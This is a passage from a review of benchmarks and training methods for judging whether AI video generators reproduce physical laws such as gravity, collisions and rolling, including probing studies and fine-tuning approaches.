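This formula gives substantial credit to incorrect motion. If both balls landed at the same moment, F₂ would be 1 and the clip would still score 0.67. Two pendulums with lengths of 2 and 1 that swung in step would score 0.83. Averages of 0.5 or lower therefore suggest that many clips scored zero, which happens when an object moves in the wrong basic direction, such as a dropped ball that rises. For projectiles and momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the objects finish in the right order.

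The table gives results for the three best of the six generators. The last column shows what real recordings score under the same measurement.

| Phenomenon | Wan 2.2 (14B) | Gemini Omni Flash | Veo 3.1 | Real footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Restitution | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Friction | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Rotational inertia | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
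| Projectile motion | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Momentum | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Spring | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

No model scored above 0.42 overall, although all six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. A generator that pushed the blocks random distances would get the order right about half the time. The momentum scores are lower than that, so most clips probably had no usable collision. In one clip from Veo 3.1, the two blocks travelled the same distance, and in one from Cosmos 2.5, an open model from NVIDIA, the balls jumped onto the blocks.

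Larger models scored better on some measures and worse on others. Increasing Cosmos 2.5 from 2 to 14 billion parameters raised its friction score from 0.08 to 0.32 but lowered its restitution score from 0.27 to 0.18. Increasing Wan 2.2 from 5 to 14 billion doubled its overall score from 0.21 to 0.42, but its momentum score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to fix physical errors. They may be right, though both larger models scored higher overall and the declines are small compared with the variation between scenes.

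To test how much unwanted camera movement affects the scores, Thozhiyoor and colleagues added artificial pans and zooms of up to 10 per cent to the real recordings. Seven of the eight scores changed by no more than 0.05, but the projectile score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 when the view panned sideways. Camera movement may therefore account for some of the generators' low projectile scores, but not for the other scores in the table.

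### Can a vision-language model spot the violation?

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also used the pairs to test vision-language models as judges. Nobody can film a violation of Newtonian mechanics, and generated violations often contain other visible flaws, so the researchers simulated clips that each break exactly one invariant. They mixed these with correct clips and asked four models to pass or fail each one.

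Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 66 per cent. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 per cent and two Qwen models got 50 and 54, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90 per cent on springs and 84 per cent on friction, but only 47 per cent on rolling cylinders. The instructions named the phenomenon without stating the expected relation, so in the cylinder test a model had to know that the solid cylinder should arrive first and also see which one did.

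Models seem much better at the second half of that task. In *PhysQ2QBench* (2026), Cui, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol specific conditions to check, such as which of two events came first. On videos with known answers, its score exactly matched the reference 95 per cent of the time. The earlier result came from a different model, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest having a program apply the law and asking the model only what happened.

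### Forty small experiments

Principia covers only mechanics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 40 tasks that also cover optics, liquids, melting and freezing, electromagnetism, flowing sand and surface tension. GPT-Image-2.5 generated the first frames, so the test needs no filmed experiments. Eight generators made four clips per task, 1,280 in all.

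Many of the tasks need only one object. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v reaches a maximum height of v²/4g and lands at a distance of v²/g, so the height is a quarter of the distance at any speed. A ball that rolls without slipping moves forward at a speed equal to its rotation rate times its radius. Both relations can be checked without knowing the video's scale or frame rate.

Most measured errors e become marks through the formula

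s = 1 / (1 + |e|/a)

where a is the error that halves the mark. The physics score P is the average mark for the task, multiplied by 100. Separately, a vision-language model rates from 0 to 100 whether the clip is consistent and shows what the test needs (C). The final score is

S = 0.15·C + 0.85·P if C is at least 80, and S = 0.15·C otherwise

This gate can change the final score greatly. Water should expand by about 9 per cent when it freezes, but a clip in which nothing freezes would still get a physics score of about 96, because the test tolerates large errors in height. Wan 2.2 got a physics score of 95.8 on this task, but all its clips failed the gate, so its final score was 0. The drawback is that a consistent clip with entirely wrong physics still gets a final score of 15.

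Seedance 2.5 had the best overall score, 57.76 out of 100. Free fall averaged 26.61 across the eight models, although every clip passed the gate. Nearly 15 of those points came from consistency, and the average physics score was only 13.9. One of the two measurements checks whether the motion follows the 1 : 3 : 5 proportion of a real fall, and a ball falling at constant speed would score 0.12 out of 1 on it.

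All eight models scored between 93 and 99 on communicating vessels, in which liquid in connected tubes should settle at the same level. This is weak evidence that they understand liquids, because the error is the difference in level divided by at least the height of the whole frame. The difference would have to equal that full height to halve the score, and an obvious difference of a tenth of the frame still scores 0.91 out of 1. If a ring and a solid sphere rolled down a slope in the same time, when the ring should take 20 per cent longer, the clip would score only 0.38. Differences in score between tasks therefore don't reflect difficulty alone.

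The hardest task was a floating piece of ice with a stone inside. The floating ice displaces enough water to support the stone's weight. Once the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume, which is less, so the water level should fall. All eight models got a physics score of 0, and the average final score was 3.45. Most clips also failed the gate. Seedance 2.5 did well (95.6) on a simpler task, in which plain ice melts and the level should stay the same. A model that never changes the water level would produce both results.

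### Checking the measurements

Gao and colleagues tested their measuring programs on 480 animated clips whose motion was computed from the relevant laws. The average physics score was 97.5, so the programs recognise correct motion in clean, simple pictures. The test does not show how well the programs handle blurred or deforming objects, or whether they give low scores to incorrect motion.

They also compared the scores with human judgments. The measurements ranked two clips of the same task as a human rater did, ties included, 51.6 per cent of the time. A vision-language model asked to score the clips directly matched the rater 43.4 per cent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 56.6 per cent of the time. The measurements come close to the rate of agreement between people, but that rate is low. People can't settle many of these comparisons by eye, so agreement with them is a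 limited check on a measurement that may be more precise than their judgment.

In PVBench, Chen and colleagues found a much larger advantage for measurement. They use specialised vision programs to estimate quantities such as position, speed and rotation, and leave only 4 of 25 physical properties entirely to a vision-language model. On properties scored by both methods, the measured scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the vision-language model's scores. Each human rating averaged the scores of ten trained raters, which removes much of the disagreement that Gao and colleagues ran into. Some of the advantage may also come from tuning, since two of the settings Chen and colleagues chose were those that agreed best with people.

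Their results agree with those of *T2VPhysBench* on mechanics and conservation laws, which had the lowest scores of the four physical groups for most models, between 18.7 and 30.0 out of 100. Motion and the persistence of objects scored between 48 and 61. Supplying a first frame raised the mechanics score for some models and lowered it for others, by about five points at most.

### Wan 2.2 comes first in one test and fifth in another

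Wan 2.2, the only generator in both tests, had the highest score in Principia but came fifth of eight in the test by Gao and colleagues. The table shows their results, and its last column averages the final scores for only the 15 tasks on motion, collisions, rolling, friction and pendulums.

| Model | Final score | Physics score without the gate | Final score, 15 mechanics tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
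| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 54.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.9 | 49.1 | 57.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.5 | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 30.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 |

The gate explains little, because Wan 2.2 is still fifth without it, even though the gate reduced its marks to zero on several tasks. The choice of phenomena explains a little more. Wan 2.2 rises to fourth on the mechanics tasks, which resemble Principia's.

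The two tests also treat unusable clips differently. Principia gives a clip 0 if its objects move in the wrong direction, and otherwise counts the measurement in full. Gao and colleagues' gate uses a vision-language model to judge the whole clip, so it can reject a clip whose motion is measurable. Their Wan 2.2 clips also had a lower resolution, 832 by 464 pixels compared with 1280 by 720.

Most of the difference, though, probably comes from which models each benchmark tested. Principia included none of the four models ahead of Wan 2.2, and compared it only with Veo 3.1, Gemini Omni Flash, Cosmos 2.5 and its own smaller version. Wan 2.2 led Gemini Omni Flash by only 0.01, far too little to call it the better model. On the motion and energy tasks in PhysQ2QBench, Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Cosmos 3 Super are again ahead of Wan 2.2, and Cosmos 2.5 is again behind it. The three benchmarks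 therefore agree fairly well on the order of the models they share.

### When ratios fail, and objects that behave too much alike

A ratio cancels an unknown scale only if the scale stays the same throughout the measurement. An object that drifts away from the camera shrinks, and so does every distance it covers on the screen. Cui and colleagues write the measured ratio of two fall distances as

d₂/d₁ = (Z₁/Z₂) · (Y₂/Y₁)

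where Y is the true distance fallen and Z is the distance from the camera. If the true ratio is 4 and the ball drifts from 1.10 to 1.20 units away, the clip shows 4 × 1.10/1.20, or 3.67. The ball seems to break the law of falling bodies even though it obeys it. Their program estimates the change in depth and corrects for it. On motion-capture recordings with known positions, this reduced the error in the depth ratio from 12.5 to 4.6 per cent. It works only for balls on straight paths and a fixed camera.

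PhysQ2QBench also uses the same kinds of scene to test separately whether the event happens, whether it changes in the right direction when the starting conditions change, and whether two objects in one clip come out in the right order. Of its two numerical tests, one compares a single object with itself over time and the other compares two objects. Both scores are the smaller of the measured and predicted ratios divided by the larger, so a measured ratio 1.5 times too large scores 0.67.

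Scores for comparing two objects were lower than scores for one object in 42 of 48 cases, covering eight models and six areas of physics. MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 together averaged 0.76 for single objects and 0.67 for pairs.

The errors on pairs have a direction. In about three quarters of the clips from these two models, the objects behaved more alike than the law predicts. Cui and colleagues measure how much of the predicted difference survives as

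G = |log R(measured)| / |log R(predicted)|

where R is the ratio between the two objects' responses. The median was 0.33 for Seedance 2.5 and 0.17 for MiniMax H3. If two fall times should differ by a factor of 1.41, those values correspond to factors of about 1.12 and 1.06. Both balls fall, perhaps even in the right order, but almost together.

This tendency may also have raised some of the scores in Principia. Gemini Omni Flash and Wan 2.2 did best on friction and rotational inertia. Two blocks on matching slopes should arrive together, and two cylinders nearly together, so a generator that moves both objects alike gets these cases almost right without representing mass or inertia. The spring and the falling balls are better evidence, because in those cases the law requires the two objects to move differently.

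## What video models learn about motion, and what extra training changes

A generator that shows two balls dropped from different heights landing at almost the same time may have learned a rough version of the law of falling, in which height matters too little. Or it may be reproducing the most similar clips from its training, few of which would show two balls dropped from different heights. Testing released generators can't easily settle this, because outsiders rarely know whether the training footage contained scenes like the test. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore trained their own generators from scratch on clips whose contents they controlled completely.

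### Inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues trained diffusion transformers of 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million two-dimensional clips from a simple simulator. Each 32-frame clip showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling. In the training clips, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. In each test, the model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest.

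A program then located each ball by its colour, computed its speed in every frame and averaged the difference from the correct speed:

e = average of |v(generated) − v(simulated)|

On the simulator's own clips this comes to 0.010, which is the error of the measuring program itself.

For constant-speed motion inside the training range, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an error of 0.012, which is practically perfect. When the radius, the speed or both were outside the range, its error rose to 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably help. The error of a 90-million-parameter model outside the range was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of clips rose from 30,000 to 3 million. A 456-million-parameter model did no better outside the range. This is a serious failure because the ball only has to keep moving as it does in the first three frames.

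Stable Video Diffusion, trained on internet video and then fine-tuned on the constant-speed clips, still had a much larger error outside the training range (0.908) than inside it (0.051). In the collision task, adding a text description of the starting conditions increased the errors outside the range.

The models did much better with gaps inside the training range than with values outside it. When the training speeds covered only 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, a ball that started at a speed between the two bands tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the model mostly kept the speed correct. In collisions, errors were small for pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for pairs outside the region those examples covered.

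Kang and colleagues also tested familiar objects in new combinations. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and hit one another. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations out of training and used them for the test. Ten people judged whether each clip looked physically wrong. They rejected 67 per cent of clips from a model trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent after training on 30, and 10 per cent after training on 60. They rejected 24 per cent of clips from a smaller model trained on all 60.

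Scale therefore helped with new combinations, though the training set also became more varied as it grew from 600,000 clips to 6 million. Kang and colleagues credit the variety. Jeong and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since their picture generators got worse as more pairs of properties were missing from training, even though the number of pictures stayed about the same. The 10 per cent figure probably understates subtle errors, because the judges had to go by their first impression.

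### Copying the nearest clip

Kang and colleagues tested how a model handles motion without a matching training example by training it on balls that all moved from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, then giving it slower balls. The model sped them up. When they added mirrored copies of the training clips, some slow balls reversed direction after the opening frames. The laws of motion don't explain this reversal, but copying the closest training clip might, since that clip could well be a mirrored one.

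Further tests showed which features decide the match. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model was given opening frames with a blue ball and turned it into a blue square. It also turned red squares into balls, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the colour and changed the size. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it made slow blue balls speed up. Overall, colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. Size had only slightly more influence than speed, and the model often kept both correct. The order stayed the same with a different video compressor.

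Shape may rank last because confusing one shape with another adds little to the training loss. A ball and a square of the same width, for example, differ over only about a fifth of the square's area. Kang and colleagues suggest this ranking may explain why video generators often fail to keep an object's shape.

The results suggest that the models copy when tested outside their training range, but don't show that they only copy. Copying a single clip wouldn't produce correct motion at a speed between two training speeds, or a believable pile-up of objects that never appeared together. Large commercial models were trained on far more than balls and bars, so an everyday scene is more likely to fall within the range of their training examples than outside it. If they learn the same way as the tested models, they should do well where footage is plentiful and fail with unusual speeds, sizes or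 arrangements.

### Falling too slowly

Released video generators make objects fall too slowly, though this ought to be one of the easy cases. Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered first frames with a sports ball at a known height of 0.5 to 4 metres, and computed each clip's acceleration from the height and the fall time. Across six models, the average was between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth and about 1.6 on the Moon.

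Stating the height, the ball's diameter and the camera's distance in the prompt did not help consistently. The average for the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan rose from 1.81 to 2.06, while Veo 3's fell from 2.27 to 1.63. Larger models were no better. Cosmos fell from 1.85 with 2 billion parameters to 1.51 with 14 billion.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest several causes, including slow-motion footage in the training data, the compression of several frames into one, and later training that rewards attractive clips. Slow-motion footage would fit the copying account, since people often film a lone falling object that way, but it can't explain why two balls in the same clip fall at different rates. In the smaller versions of Wan and Cosmos, the upper ball covered the same distance in less time than the lower one, but in the larger versions it took longer.

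### Changing one thing in the scene

A law of motion doesn't depend on the camera's position or an object's colour, so the predictions of a model that has learned one shouldn't either. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests this with realistic computer-generated scenes in which an object falls off an edge, collides with another, or rolls behind another and reappears. It changes the viewpoint, the surroundings, the kind of object or its appearance, one at a time. Each scene has three reference outcomes with different physical settings, and the model's video is scored against the one it matches best. This reduces the penalty for a valid outcome that differs from a single recording.

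A clip passes if its background, motion, object appearance, object shape and physical plausibility all reach thresholds set from human ratings, and no object disappears. MiniMax H3 did best, with 36 per cent of its clips passing. Cosmos 3 Super passed on 19 per cent when given one opening frame and 30 per cent when given five, which also show how the object is moving. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5 again did worse than the 2-billion version, passing on 8 per cent from one frame compared with 12 per cent. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also saw no consistent gain from model size in *Principia*.

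The benchmark measures the effect of each change as

sensitivity = average score difference between versions / average score difference between seeds

A value of 1 means that the change alters the clip's quality as much as a new seed does. For most models, a new colour or texture had the smallest effect. New surroundings and new viewpoints had large effects, although moving the camera does not change the motion. MiniMax H3 was the steadiest model when the object or its appearance changed, but it was very sensitive to viewpoint and surroundings.

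The viewpoint effect is evidence against the generator having learned a physical law, but weaker evidence than it may seem. The measure compares clip quality and does not test whether the ball lands in the same place, so a generator whose clips were equally bad from every angle would be rated consistent. Some of the effect could also come from the automatic judges, if they are less accurate at certain angles.

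Chains of events also test whether a model carries a scene's physical state forward. *Apple-π* (2026) compares scenes governed by one law with scenes where the result of one law is the starting point for the next, as when an object falls and then hits something. The chained scenes were generally harder. Video models also scored lower on real scenes than on simulated ones, though the same laws applied.

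### The case that video models do generalise

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) read the evidence much more favourably in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They argue that video models are on the way to a general understanding of vision, much as language models acquired a general command of language. They tested Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task, giving it a picture and an instruction but no extra training. The tasks included outlining objects, removing blocks from a pile in a safe order, and showing burning, floating and air resistance.

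Veo 3 can do things nobody trained it to do. It solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, its predecessor from about six months earlier. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture containing one to nine of them, it showed the right number in up to 93 per cent of cases within ten attempts. Simply copying the most similar training example can't explain a correct path through a new maze.

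Allowing ten attempts makes the results look better, however. If attempts succeed independently, a generator could solve 78 per cent of mazes within ten tries while solving as few as 14 per cent on a single try (1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78). A language model also rewrites Veo's prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that it probably supplied some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles. But they found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

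The evidence on physics is much thinner. It consists of examples that the researchers judged themselves, with twelve clips per task, and they took any success rate above zero as a sign of ability. That standard suits solving a maze, but a physical law has to hold in every clip. None of the seven tasks they measured systematically was about physics, because they considered existing physics benchmarks sufficient. Three of the researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ, the benchmark in which generated clips poorly matched recordings of real experiments.

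*VGI-Bench* (2026) found that generated videos can break physical laws when the prompt sets a goal. In one clip, a laptop tilts up and the cup on its lid stays where it is. In such cases, models may produce an outcome that looks like the goal without the physical steps that would lead there.

### What the networks hold inside

Another way to test whether a model has learned a physical law or memorized examples is to look for physical quantities inside the network. Researchers train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity such as speed from the network's internal signals. If such a simple formula works on new clips, the signals must already contain the quantity in an accessible form.

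Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, applied probes to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which analyse video rather than generate it. The probes classified clips as possible or impossible; in the impossible ones, an object vanishes or a cube becomes a cone. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose sharply from chance, about 50 per cent, to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. Speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers, but the direction of motion became readable only at that depth.

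The networks stored this information differently from a physics engine. Acceleration was available without any sign that the network had first computed velocity, and the signals for direction had almost nothing in common with those for impossible events. Joseph and colleagues conclude that such networks build separate representations for separate tasks.

Video generators contain information about whether a clip is physically possible. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three generators backwards, from a finished video towards noise, and probed the intermediate states. Probes on the smallest version of Wan separated possible from impossible clips with 81 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that enters Wan's denoiser reached only 50 per cent, so the denoiser must build the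 signal. On the thrown-ball clips of Kang and colleagues, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting speed nearly as well.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed larger models with simulated clips of rolling, colliding and thrown balls. They added noise to each clip, passed it through the denoiser once, and read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from its activations. The best signals came from the 1 to 2 per cent of patches around the object. They could read gravity at a single point in time, although no single frame reveals it, so the denoiser must combine information from across the clip and store it where the ball is.

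They then kept each probe's formula and changed the scene, for example by replacing the ball with a can, adding more balls or moving the camera. They refitted only the scale and offset, using ten clips. They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The median R² fell only from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but from 0.84 to 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. Changes of viewpoint worsened the predictions most, as in the benchmark by Begiristain and colleagues.

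The signals also affect what the model draws. Kneifl and colleagues took starting noises that produced a ball rolling left and pushed the denoiser's signals towards the probe's "right" direction in the early steps. This reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt asking for a roll to the right. The prompt worked in 30 per cent of cases for Wan and in less than 5 per cent for the other two models. The method has worked only for direction so far.

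These experiments weaken the idea that generators store only images from past clips, but they don't show that generators apply physical laws. A probe reads a state, such as a ball's speed, and Kneifl and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the model relates such states correctly. The denoiser also had an easier task than in ordinary use, because it received a faint copy of a correct video, whereas a generator starting from pure noise has no correct motion to recover.

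### Training on falling objects

If a model already represents gravity but uses that representation badly, a little training might be enough to correct the problem. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested this on the 5-billion-parameter Wan model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained the adapter for 5,000 steps on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls, which took about six hours on two GPUs.

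They also tried the recipe of PISA, an earlier two-stage method. The generator first trains on simulated clips of falling objects. It then makes its own clips, a segmentation network outlines the falling object in each frame, and the generator's reward rises with the overlap between these outlines and the correct ones. The original recipe used 5,000 simulated videos, while the rerun used the same 100 clips as the adapter, a lower resolution and only 10 denoising steps.

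| Version | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 5B, unchanged | 1.81 | 1.24 | 0.26–8.26 |
| Wan 5B with the adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | 1.24–16.64 |
| Wan 5B, reduced PISA recipe | 4.07 | 3.63 | 0.89–10.72 |
| Model given the first and last frames | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03–23.70 |
| Model given the ball's path | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.04–3.22 |

The adapter brought the average acceleration to about two thirds of Earth's gravity, but individual balls still fell at rates ranging from lunar gravity to well above the correct value. The adapter did better than PISA here, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method, because the rerun left out much of the original recipe.

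Some of the gain carried over to new situations. When two balls were dropped together, the average gap between their fall times over the same distance narrowed from about four frames to one, and the widest gaps from 35 frames to 8. Blocks sliding down ramps also moved more realistically, although this test had only 12 scenes. On PISA's 361 recordings of real objects falling onto cluttered surfaces, the average error in position shrank by 14 per cent with the adapter and 17 per cent with the reduced PISA recipe. The overlap between the generated and real objects rose from 0.073 to 0.086 and 0.089 respectively, which is still very low.

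Thozhiyoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the necessary knowledge but gave it too little weight. The copying account could also explain much of this result. The test heights for single balls came from the same 0.5 to 4 metre range as the training heights, and a model that treated two balls as two familiar drops would also pass the two-ball test. A drop from 20 metres would better test whether the adapter taught a law. The ramp results are the best evidence of wider learning, but motion on a ramp also depends on gravity. None of these results shows a gain on springs, collisions or pendulums.

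PISA's developers named generalisation as a key limitation of their method. Begiristain and colleagues also note that this kind of training does not guarantee robust results.

### Rewards from measured motion

PISA's reward needs a correct clip to compare with. NewtonRewards, a later method, rewards a generator for motion that has the mathematical form of a law, so the reward needs no matching recording. A frozen network estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between two frames, and this serves as the velocity v. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount in every step, so the quantity

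d = v(t + 1) − 2·v(t) + v(t − 1)

should be zero. Training rewards clips in which d is small. A clip in which the object never moves, or disappears, would also score well, so another reward checks that the object persists, using its appearance as a stand-in for its mass.

The developers report better motion in five kinds of scene: free fall, two kinds of throw, and sliding up or down a ramp. They report that the gains persist at heights, speeds and levels of friction outside the training set. These tests cover a wider range than the adapter's did, but all five scenes involve constant acceleration, so they provide no evidence about pendulums, springs or collisions.

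The formula also misses some errors. A ball that falls as it would on the Moon has constant acceleration, and a ball that falls at constant speed has a constant acceleration of zero, so both satisfy d = 0. The reward therefore encourages smooth, lawful-looking motion but cannot set the strength of gravity by itself. A comparison by Thozhiyoor and colleagues indicates that it also doesn't check relations between objects, so two balls could each fall smoothly at different rates and still earn the reward.

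### Learning from a model that understands video

VideoREPA transfers knowledge from a network trained to understand video into a video generator. The idea rests on results such as those in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), which tested V-JEPA. This network learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in its own internal representation. It identified the physically impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark and 62 per cent on a harder one. Networks that predicted pixels scored around chance.

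During the extra training, the generator and the frozen understanding network process the same clip. Forcing the generator to copy the other network's signals could damage what it has already learned, so VideoREPA compares only relations. In simplified form, the added loss is

L = average of |cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)|

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the generator's signals at two places in the clip, uᵢ and uⱼ are the understanding network's signals at the same places, and cos measures how similar two signals are. If the understanding network treats a ball before and after a bounce as closely related, the generator learns to do so too.

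The developers report that their model scores higher for plausibility than CogVideoX, the generator they started from, on a benchmark of general prompts. The method isn't tied to one law, so its gains could in principle spread more widely than those of training on falls. But tests on general prompts don't separate familiar heights and objects from unfamiliar ones, so they can't show whether the gains spread that far.

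The results of Esmati and colleagues cast some doubt on the reasoning behind alignment, because their generators already separated possible from impossible clips better than the understanding networks did. The tests differ, though, since V-JEPA scored its 98 per cent without a trained probe. Still, the generator may have the information but fail to use it. When Esmati and colleagues disturbed a generator's layers one at a time, the layers that most affected the output's plausibility were generally not those where plausibility was easiest to read. Alignment may help by bringing the information to where the generator needs it, but that is a guess.

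*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) uses the information without training the generator further. A probe can estimate plausibility before denoising finishes, so the method can steer the rest of the process or search several unfinished clips for the more plausible ones. However, it can only choose from what the generator can produce, so it is unlikely to help with a law that the generator nearly always breaks.

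### Letting a simulator supply the motion

A physics simulator can compute the motion in a video, which generators do badly. Usually, a program first estimates the shapes, positions and materials of the objects in the first frame. The simulator then computes how the objects move, and a generator or a conventional renderer turns that motion into realistic frames. *World Models* (2026), a survey, suggests such combinations as one way forward, because generators learn regularities that correlate with physics but don't enforce its laws.

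Using a simulator resembles supplying boxes for a large number of objects, because the difficult calculation happens outside the generator. A simulator also isn't limited to the range of the training data, so it computes a fall from 40 metres as easily as one from 4. However, it handles only the objects and laws its programmers included, and its answer is only as good as the estimate of the scene. A photograph doesn't reveal a block's mass or how slippery a ramp is, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues think these methods can't yet handle complex real scenes.

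The generator also has to follow the motion it receives. Thozhiyoor and colleagues gave one model the correct path of the ball from release to impact, but the ball in its clips had an average acceleration of 0.38 m/s², the lowest in their comparison. They suspect that the model has trouble with rapid motion. One test of one model isn't enough to judge the whole path-following approach, but it shows that a model given a correct path can still produce a wrong clip.
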